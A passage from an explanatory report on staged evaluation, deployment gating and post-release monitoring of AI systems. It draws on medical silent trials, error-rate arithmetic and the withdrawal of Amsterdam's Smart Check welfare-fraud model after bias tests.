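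- A *metrics hub* turns the results into regularly published indicators of how useful a system is, how much friction it causes and how resilient it is.

Waters calls the variety in how people use AI "user entropy". FRAME is designed to measure this variety, which benchmarks exclude as noise. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which employees with generative AI handled more tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and felt more fragmented. Capability scores alone would have suggested a gain in productivity. Such a study helps one employer, whereas FRAME is meant to gather comparable evidence from many workplaces over time.

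The sandbox can't replace a local test, because its remote participants work on set tasks and don't have 30 pupils waiting for a quiz. The setting lies somewhere between a benchmark and a field evaluation. A school district could use the published indicators to draw up a shortlist of chatbots, then try the best ones in its own classrooms.

### Four levels for development projects

Organisations that fund work in poorer countries have a simpler set of steps. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes a framework from the Center for Global Development, The Agency Fund and J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The framework's four levels cover the model, the product, the user and the impact on people's lives.

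Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial, described in the section on performance, shows how the levels fit together:

| Level | Question | In the Kenyan clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Is the model accurate, reliable and unbiased? | Experts rated 92% of the advice in red alerts as mostly or definitely sound |
| Product | Can people access, understand and use the tool? | Officers received the advice during the visit |
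| User | Does the tool change what users do? | Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the alerts reviewed |
| Impact | Do people's lives improve? | The trial found no clear difference in treatment failure |

An evaluator who finds a problem at the user level has good reason to fix it before paying for a large impact trial. IDinsight also argues for *process evaluations*, which examine how staff deliver a programme. In Kenya, a process evaluation could have investigated why officers disregarded so much good advice.

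IDinsight also worked with The Agency Fund and the Center for Global Development on a *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* reports that officials at a discussion of the playbook wanted to know how to judge the particular systems they buy. One conclusion was "Evaluate the service, not the technology". For a clinic, the service includes the officer who reads the system's advice and the time they have to read it.

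### AI Deployment Trials

Medical researchers have long tested new drugs in phases, giving them to a few people before giving them to thousands. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapted these phases to AI in healthcare.

In *AI Deployment Trials*, Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes five stages of assessment that aren't limited to medicine. He wants to close what he calls the "deployment gap", the difference between a system's performance in testing and in use. According to ITU's *Emerging research and applications at the frontier*, he divides this gap into four parts: data, evaluation, system and society. The chest X-ray system that failed in Sonipat had at least two of these problems, because the images were different (data) and nobody on site could catch its errors (system).

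The table applies Ravindran's stages to the visit summariser. The examples are invented.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Example | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stress testing | Try to provoke hidden failures | Give it staged consultations with two similar drug names or three people talking at once | Nobody |
| 2. Shadow deployment | Run it on live inputs and examine discrepancies | It summarises real visits, and researchers compare the results with the doctors' own instructions | Patients, but only through the recording |
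| 3. Controlled deployment | Let it affect a limited number of people | Ten doctors use it and approve every summary | Those doctors' patients |
| 4. Impact trial | Measure the difference in outcomes | Half the clinics use it, and the hospital compares return visits | Patients at those clinics |
| 5. Continuous monitoring | Watch for changes after release | The hospital counts corrections each week | All patients |

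Ravindran requires a system to be both safe and more useful than the alternative. A summariser that did no harm but made no difference to patients or doctors would therefore fail, even though it might pass a review of safety alone.

Ravindran's centre has built software that sends test prompts to a chatbot through its normal interface, including WhatsApp-style apps, and scores the replies. He suggests using it in every stage except the impact trial. That exception makes sense because software can generate thousands of questions and check the answers, but the answers can't show whether patients recovered.

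Some fairness problems can appear before anyone uses a system. Ravindran reports a test in which models recommended places to study. Cues about a student's gender led to stereotyped recommendations even when the student's interests stayed the same, and signs of social class affected access to elite institutions. A developer could run such a test in the first stage.

Ravindran also wants a review board and wants ethics considered at every stage. This is sensible because the ethical problems change as more people are exposed to the system. Before stress testing begins, the board should decide whether anyone should build the system at all. During shadow deployment, it needs to know whether patients agreed to be recorded. During controlled deployment, it should check whether they can refuse or correct a summary. The board also needs the power to stop a trial. If the hospital has already signed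 a five-year contract, members may feel they have little choice but to approve the next stage.

### What a shadow deployment can find

In medicine, a shadow deployment is usually called a *silent trial*, because the clinicians never see the outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce CANAIRI, an international group developing guidance for these trials. They think hospitals run silent trials too rarely and check too little when they do.

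*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 on the measure used for Epic's sepsis alert, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data. No infant's care had depended on the bad predictions. The researchers also found that patients didn't know how the model would be used in their care, and took this into account when designing its interface.

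McCradden and colleagues list several other uses for a silent trial, such as choosing an alarm threshold. Suppose a new alarm would have gone off 40 times a day at one threshold and eight times a day at another. If the nurses can respond to about ten alarms a day, only the second threshold is practical, and the hospital can look up which patients that threshold would have missed.

A silent trial can also check fairness with local patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* treats subgroup comparisons as a core requirement of this stage. It also requires developers to document stress tests on inputs such as scans distorted by metal before the next stage. Ravindran puts stress tests before the silent trial. Either order is safe as long as the tests are finished before anyone acts on the output.

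A silent trial can't show how people will react to a system. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on stored images but failed in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial using the nurses' ordinary images would probably have recorded the rejections, but the disruption would have been much harder to detect, because nurses who aren't waiting for a result don't have to retake photographs or deal with a growing queue.

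The silence also creates an ethical problem. Suppose the kidney model flags an infant whom the doctors consider healthy. If the researchers warn the doctors, they change the care they are supposed to observe, but if they stay quiet, a sick child may go untreated. Staying quiet is easy to defend when nobody knows whether the model works, and this model's first predictions were worthless, but it becomes harder as evidence in the model's favour accumulates. The researchers should agree beforehand on when to warn the doctors and when to end the trial.

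### Where the procedures check each criterion

| Procedure | Performance | Fairness | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLE | In the trial and the analysis | In recruitment, and by comparing schools during monitoring | In the context brief, and through consent and limits on data |
| Four levels | At every level | Bias in the model, at the first level | No level of its own |
| AI Deployment Trials | At every stage, with outcomes in the impact trial | Through fairness metrics that can serve several stages | At every stage, with a review board |
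| Silent trial | On local, live inputs | By comparing local subgroups | Through data security and patient engagement |

Ethics is the least developed of the three areas. The procedures are clearer about when evaluators should consider it than about what would make a system fail on ethical grounds. A hospital could fill this gap with the kind of test described earlier, for example by requiring that at least 95% of trial attempts to refuse a recording succeed.

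### How to set a gate

A *gate* is a decision point between stages, where a system must meet set conditions to continue. The people who set the gate have to choose what to measure, how many cases to collect and what result is good enough. They should also decide what happens if the system fails. *RISED* (2026), a framework for high-stakes systems such as medical ones, specifies metrics, default thresholds and confidence intervals for the gate before deployment.

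In a hypothetical example, a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit and loosens its oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases. To work out how high the true error rate could still be, call that rate p. The chance that a single case has no serious errors is 1 − p, so if the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row have none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

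The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 cases this gives 2.95%, and for 500 it gives 0.60%. When p is small, it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting the bound down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

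After 100 cases without a serious error, the AI could still be making one for every 34 patients, which is a good reason for the physician to keep reviewing its decisions. After 500, it could still be making one for every 167. That rate might be acceptable for acne creams but not for a drug that can kill.

A gate can let a bad system through or stop a good one. The table shows how often a system would pass under three possible rules.

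| True rate of serious errors | No errors allowed in 100 cases | No errors allowed in 500 cases | One error allowed in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 3% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The number of errors a system is allowed in a test should depend on the error rate of existing care. Suppose doctors make serious errors in 1% of acne prescriptions. A rule that allows no errors in 500 cases would stop a system with an error rate of only 0.1% about 39% of the time, leaving patients with care that has ten times the error rate. Allowing one error in 500 is a better rule here, because it usually passes that system and still has a 96% chance of stopping one that is no better than the doctors.

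### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations assume that the physician notices every serious error. If they notice only half, the bounds double to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. A physician who has just approved 99 sensible prescriptions may check the hundredth less carefully, so it would be worth planting a few bad ones to see how many they catch.

The early patients also have to resemble the later ones. If the first 500 mostly have mild acne, the results are weak evidence of how well the system will work for people with severe acne or with a different condition that looks similar.

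Checking fairness takes more cases than checking overall safety. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which inflammation can look different. Even if the system makes no serious errors among them, its true rate of serious errors for this group could be almost 6%. The clinic could recruit more of these patients or have the physician continue approving their prescriptions for longer. But continued approval could make these patients wait longer, so the clinic should check that the extra protection doesn't make their service worse.

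Tests done before a system's release may be unable to measure how often very rare harms occur. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reviews AI that identifies the structures around the gallbladder, which could help surgeons avoid cutting the bile duct. It recommends stronger evidence the closer an AI's output comes to an irreversible action, starting with tests of a fixed model on new data, followed by a silent trial, small live studies and then comparative trials.

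Suppose surgeons injure the duct in three of every 1,000 operations. Even without AI, a series of 500 operations would have no injuries 22% of the time, so an injury-free series would be weak evidence that the AI helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI had halved the injury rate, researchers would need nearly 16,000 operations with it and as many without it.

Early stages therefore have to use substitute measures, such as how accurately the AI marks the duct, while hospitals keep counting injuries after the system is released. The review warns that better technical performance can justify the next study but can't be assumed to mean fewer injuries.

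### Do the procedures lead to better decisions?

Nobody has shown that CIRCLE does. Its classroom is an illustration, with no real teachers or results, just like Holmes and colleagues' rail operator.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that the extra cost yields more valid measurements. This is plausible, but the measurements are of little use if they arrive after the district has bought the chatbot. Researchers could test the whole procedure by taking 40 districts that are about to choose a chatbot, randomly giving half of them a CIRCLE evaluation and letting the rest choose as usual. A year later, the researchers could compare what students had learned, how many districts had dropped their chatbot and how much each group had spent.

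Until somebody runs such a trial, a single school would do best to adopt the parts of the procedure that take little time. It takes perhaps a few days to write down a concern, a definition and an acceptable limit before a pilot, and doing so makes a bad result harder to explain away. The full procedure is easier to justify when many schools can share the findings or when mistakes would be very serious.

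The evidence for introducing a system in stages is somewhat better, because the kidney case shows that a silent trial can catch a useless model before it reaches patients. But a single case can't show how often hospitals would benefit from one.

### When the model changes between stages

A staged assessment can take more than a year. The vendor may replace the model in that time, and the evidence from the early stages would then be about the old model.

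One solution is to freeze the model, as the surgical review recommends for validation on new data. This makes the results easy to interpret, but patients may end up with an outdated system. If a hospital rents a model that the vendor updates at will, it can freeze the model only if the contract forbids those updates.

Evaluators can also design trials that allow updates, as in the trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends *adaptive platform trials*, which can add new versions and drop poor ones while the trial continues, along with monitoring to determine when a system needs a new formal evaluation. A small change in wording might need only a few automated tests, while a new model that flags twice as many patients would need much more testing.

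The hospital also doesn't have to repeat every stage for a new version. Stress tests are quick, and the hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one and examine the cases where they disagree. The Australian government's *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase in new versions, for example by sending some users to the new one while the rest stay on the old one. Evidence about how people use a system may stay valid longer than evidence about its outputs. For example, doctors who ignore the summaries because they have no time to read them will still ignore them after the model improves.

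The count at a safety gate should restart after any update that could affect errors. If the vendor of the acne AI changed its model after the 300th patient, only 200 of the first 500 patients would count towards the new version, and the bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%. Otherwise a company could use one model's results to justify trust in another.

### The people in the test

Testing a live system exposes people to it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Even a silent trial of the visit summariser, in which no doctor sees the summaries, would record private conversations, and a leak of those recordings would harm patients.

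In the acne example, risk increases most sharply after the 100th patient, when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance. If the true rate of serious errors were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before the physician reviewed it. At 1%, about four would. The clinic could avoid this by having the physician approve all 500 in advance, which would take about 13 more hours at two minutes each. That seems like little extra work, although it would also delay learning how the system performs without a physician's prior approval. Quick review afterwards may be enough for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would not be enough for a drug that can cause lasting harm in a day.

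If a system prevents serious errors, each extra month of testing also harms some patients by delaying its use. An evaluator should therefore be able to name the decision that each stage could change. If a hospital would go ahead with the visit summariser whatever a second silent trial showed, it shouldn't record another thousand patients to run that trial.

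## A full assessment that ended in withdrawal: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check, assessed it in most of the ways described so far, tried it on nearly 1,600 real welfare applications and then withdrew it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in government use are comparatively rare. But journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained Smart Check and its documentation through a public records request, and published their findings in June 2025.

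Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the journalists instead designed tests for the city to run on the real data. The city then sent back totals for each demographic group. The journalists had to trust the city to report these accurately, and it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, which largely match the city's internal reports.

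### What Smart Check predicted

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review story, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

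The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The model scored how much each application deserved investigation, whether for fraud or an honest mistake, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of investigations. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

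Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are easier to understand than most.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices along with their expertise. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. The mix of cases also differed from the one the model would be used on. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

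### Approval from reviewers, rejection from the welfare council

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also carried out privacy and human rights assessments. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human checks. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

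The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members that represented welfare recipients, disagreed with the reviewers. The Smart Check team first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

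The 3% figure is a stronger argument against screening in general than against this model, since caseworkers were already searching for the same 3%. But the council had also raised the more basic question of whether the city should score applicants at all. The city responded by removing age and several other variables from the model, then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group".

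### The first bias test and the repair

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

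These comparisons use the city's chosen measure of fairness, the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The city chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
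| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last measure makes the model look unfair to Dutch applicants, and the other three make it look unfair to everyone else.

The city's measure can be equal across groups even when applicants who did nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others didn't need investigating. If the city had adjusted the model to wrongly flag exactly 15% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one. The false positive rate, in the third row, would have been a better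 choice.

The city also ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 45 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases splits the non-Western group evenly between the two labels. Weights of 1.11 and 0.91 do the same for the Western group. The model is then less likely to treat features that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that an application should be investigated.

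After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The gap grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that a model that was fair to migrants on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The figures for parents suggest he was right to worry. The city was more confident, stating in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

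### The live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, although accounts differ on the exact months. Smart Check screened all incoming applications, and people it flagged could now be investigated.

Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the applications the model flagged were about as likely to warrant investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also fared worse, a bias the city had not checked for. The model now had much the same biases as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

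The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. Suppose the model's scores were accurate for training data in which half the cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of new applications do. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting from 50% to 7% multiplies those odds by 7 ÷ 93, which gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To be 56% sure about a new applicant, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

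The city's own account of the pilot, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable than Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which calls the model "both biased and ineffective". According to the city, Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts can't both be right about the number of false positives. If caseworkers flag 100 people and half are flagged wrongly, that is 50 false positives. A model that flags 130 people and is wrong just as often produces 65. Perhaps the city meant that the *proportion* of false positives had fallen slightly, which was one of the pilot's stated goals.

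The city had some reason to be cautious about the bias results, because the gap between men and women could easily be due to chance. If the pilot included equal numbers of each, a gap of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. The reversal for nationality is probably firmer evidence, since Lighthouse Reports describes that difference as substantial.

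The pilot's design also made the model's performance hard to judge. Staff reviewed applications, but the model had replaced the old screening, so the city had no independent caseworker decisions to compare it with. The city could only compare the pilot with earlier practice, and the applicants may have changed since then. Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model would have provided a proper baseline at little extra cost.

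### Which criterion failed, and when

| Stage | Performance | Fairness | Ethical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and consultation, to March 2022 | Not yet tested | The welfare council objected to age as a feature | Reviewers approved; the welfare council rejected the project |
| First bias test, May 2022 | Not the reason for concern | Failed for migrants and men | Still disputed |
| After reweighting | Passed, at 20% more accurate than caseworkers | Passed for nationality, but not for men or parents | Still disputed |
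| Live pilot, 2023 | Failed, according to the journalists; better than before, according to the city | Failed, according to the journalists; inconclusive, according to the city | The city could not rule out discrimination |

The tests before the pilot could not have shown how the corrected model would treat future applicants. The developers had found the bias in old applications and corrected it by adjusting the weights on old cases. The model then did well on existing data, but a different mix of applicants could still produce biased results. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the correction worked only indirectly, through features such as assets and addresses.

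However, the developers could have detected some of the trouble before the pilot. They could have calculated the effect of the lower share of problem cases, and they had the data to test for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports later found this bias in the same data.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project, because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He had been willing to continue only if the city could prevent unintentional discrimination with certainty. De Koning concedes that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In April 2024 the elected city council backed the alderman.

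This condition for going ahead was badly designed because no pilot of 1,600 applications could prove the absence of discrimination. The caseworkers would have failed it too. A better condition would have set in advance the largest acceptable gap between groups and a minimum improvement over caseworkers. Based on the journalists' figures, Smart Check would still have failed the improvement requirement.

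### Did the procedure work?

On one reading, the assessment succeeded, because the city tested a promising idea, found that it didn't work and abandoned it before it could affect many more people. De Koning says the city took a scientific approach and was never committed to continuing regardless of the results. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in less than three months, so the project was not obviously foolish.

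The critics think the city was testing the wrong thing. De Zwart says the city used every tool of responsible AI and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that governments can legitimately judge people by data on past behaviour, and asks why the city doesn't look for residents who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. She thinks the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and that the money might have paid for more personal contact with residents.

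The pilot can't settle this disagreement. The Participation Council's objection to scoring applicants would have remained even if Smart Check had been accurate and fair, and a poor model doesn't show that using a better one would be wrong. But the critics have the stronger case about timing. The Participation Council stated its objection in March 2022, and the elected council could have debated it then, before the city spent more time and money and exposed applicants to the model. The elected council might reasonably have voted to continue, given how often the existing investigations found nothing.

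Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. He calls this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates, but says the council had always said so. She saw this as a reason to change how the city treats welfare recipients rather than automate the screening.

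Bodaar now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applications. In January 2024, the city abolished the Participation Council, which had been the first to object to Smart Check, because an evaluation had found that the participation system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and promises to replace the council.

The bias among caseworkers remains. Groot Wassink wrote in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every person has it. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks can reveal whom the caseworkers overlook, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, checking 500 people at random would uncover about 15 cases and inconvenience 485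 others. The city has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to Pulitzer Center.

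## Monitoring after release

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after trying it for a few months. When an organisation keeps a system for years, the evidence it gathered before release goes out of date. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but few suppliers plan for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9% of the tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

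### How a system drifts

Drift can start in four places. The examples are invented.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs (*covariate shift*) | A clinic takes on more elderly patients, who discuss more medicines at each visit |
| The link between inputs and outcomes (*concept drift*) | A new treatment improves survival, so a risk score now overstates the danger for patients with the same test results |
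| The users | Doctors check the first summaries line by line and later approve them at a glance |
| The model | The supplier replaces the model behind the visit summariser |

Dolin and colleagues add *label shift*, in which a condition becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs, as when flu becomes more common in winter. This changes the share of alarms that are correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

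The right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose twice as many wrong doses reach patients as last year. If the summaries have got worse, the hospital should go to the supplier. If the summaries are as good as before but doctors have stopped checking them, the hospital should change how doctors review them. To tell which has happened, the hospital needs to keep both the system's draft and the version the doctor approved.

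### When outcomes arrive late or never

A hospital has to wait a month to learn whether a patient came back within a month, but a chatbot's operator may never learn what happened to a person who got bad medical advice, because that person closes the window without reporting the outcome.

Many operators therefore monitor the inputs and outputs instead, which they can do immediately. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that this indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients. In the example of the new treatment, patients' test results look the same as before, so a check on the inputs would find nothing while the score got steadily worse. Indirect monitoring can also raise a false alarm, for example if a new scanner changes every image slightly without making the system less accurate.

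Dolin and colleagues propose testing in stages. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin it chose in advance, and then looks for the patients most affected. This reduces the need for expensive expert review, but the first stage can't rely on inputs alone. Experts also need to check a small random sample of cases continuously, or the hospital won't notice concept drift.

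### When success looks like failure

When people act on a system's warning and prevent the harm it predicted, they also remove the evidence that the warning was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A doctor sees the alert and gives fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

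Suppose the system flags 200 patients a month, of whom 80 would go into shock without early treatment. Before doctors acted on the alerts, 40% of the alerts were correct. Once doctors treat all 200 patients and prevent half the cases, only 40 patients go into shock, and the apparent share of correct alerts falls to 20%. A hospital that judged the system by this figure might switch it off while it was helping to prevent 40 cases a month. Retraining the model on the new records could be worse, because the model would learn that such patients are at fairly low risk and might stop flagging them.

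A model can also look accurate after release because decisions based on its predictions help make them come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get one, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. Its predictions look excellent, although some of the patients might have lived with the machine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can stay accurate after deployment while doing harm, and that a loss of accuracy can be a sign of benefit.

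Accuracy after release doesn't show whether a system is helping. The best way to find out is to use a comparison group. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, though they accept that these are slow, costly and sometimes unethical. A cheaper step is to record whether staff acted on each alert. If they nearly always did, a drop in apparent accuracy is less worrying.

Statistical methods can also correct for the effects of treatment, but they rely on assumptions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that ignoring treatment can cause false alarms about a model, partly because untreated patients are mostly those with low scores. One correction is to compare patients with the same recorded characteristics, which assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome. This fails if doctors treat everyone the system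 flags, because there are no untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

### How many cases monitoring takes

Suppose reviewers check a sample of summaries for serious errors, and the hospital wants to know if the error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its *power*) and uses the usual two-sided 5% test. The number of cases it has to review in each period is about:

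n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases each before and after the change.

A subgroup needs just as many reviewed cases, but they take much longer to accumulate. The last column assumes 1,000 visits a week.

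| Change to detect | Reviewed cases per period | Visits needed per period | Time per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3%, all patients | 3,800 | 3,800 | 4 weeks |
| 2% to 3%, a subgroup that is 5% of patients | 3,800 | 76,000 | A year and a half |
| 2% to 6%, the same subgroup | 370 | 7,400 | 7 weeks |

For a group such as women over 65 with limited English, who might make up 0.25% of patients, the hospital would need about 1.5 million visits to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. A single hospital can therefore detect only large failures in small groups.

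Monitoring the overall error rate is no substitute for monitoring each subgroup. If errors triple from 2% to 6% in a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases and stay at 2% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%. Detecting that rise would take about 81,000 reviewed cases per period, compared with 370 if reviewers concentrate on the subgroup. Hospitals should therefore review a larger share of cases from small groups than from large ones, and pool their results with other hospitals that use the same system in a similar way.

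Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely, so the hospital needs a stricter standard for each test or a second sample to confirm an alarm.

### Checking the data again and again

The sample-size formula assumes that the hospital analyses its data once, at the end. But people who monitor a system look every week, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates this with a fair coin. An analyst who applies a standard 5% test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses wrongly calls the coin biased 16.5% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an analyst who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

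*Sequential* methods allow for repeated looks. One family of them works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system's error rate is 2%. The gambler's money grows by half whenever a reviewer finds an error, and shrinks by about 1% whenever a summary is fine. These odds are fair if the claim is true, because the gains and losses then cancel out on average:

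0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The hospital can therefore check the total after every case, raise an alarm if it reaches $20, and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the true error rate is 3%, the alarm comes after about 1,400 reviewed cases on average. That is fewer than 3,800 mainly because the hospital compares the system with a fixed limit and doesn't also have to measure an earlier period.

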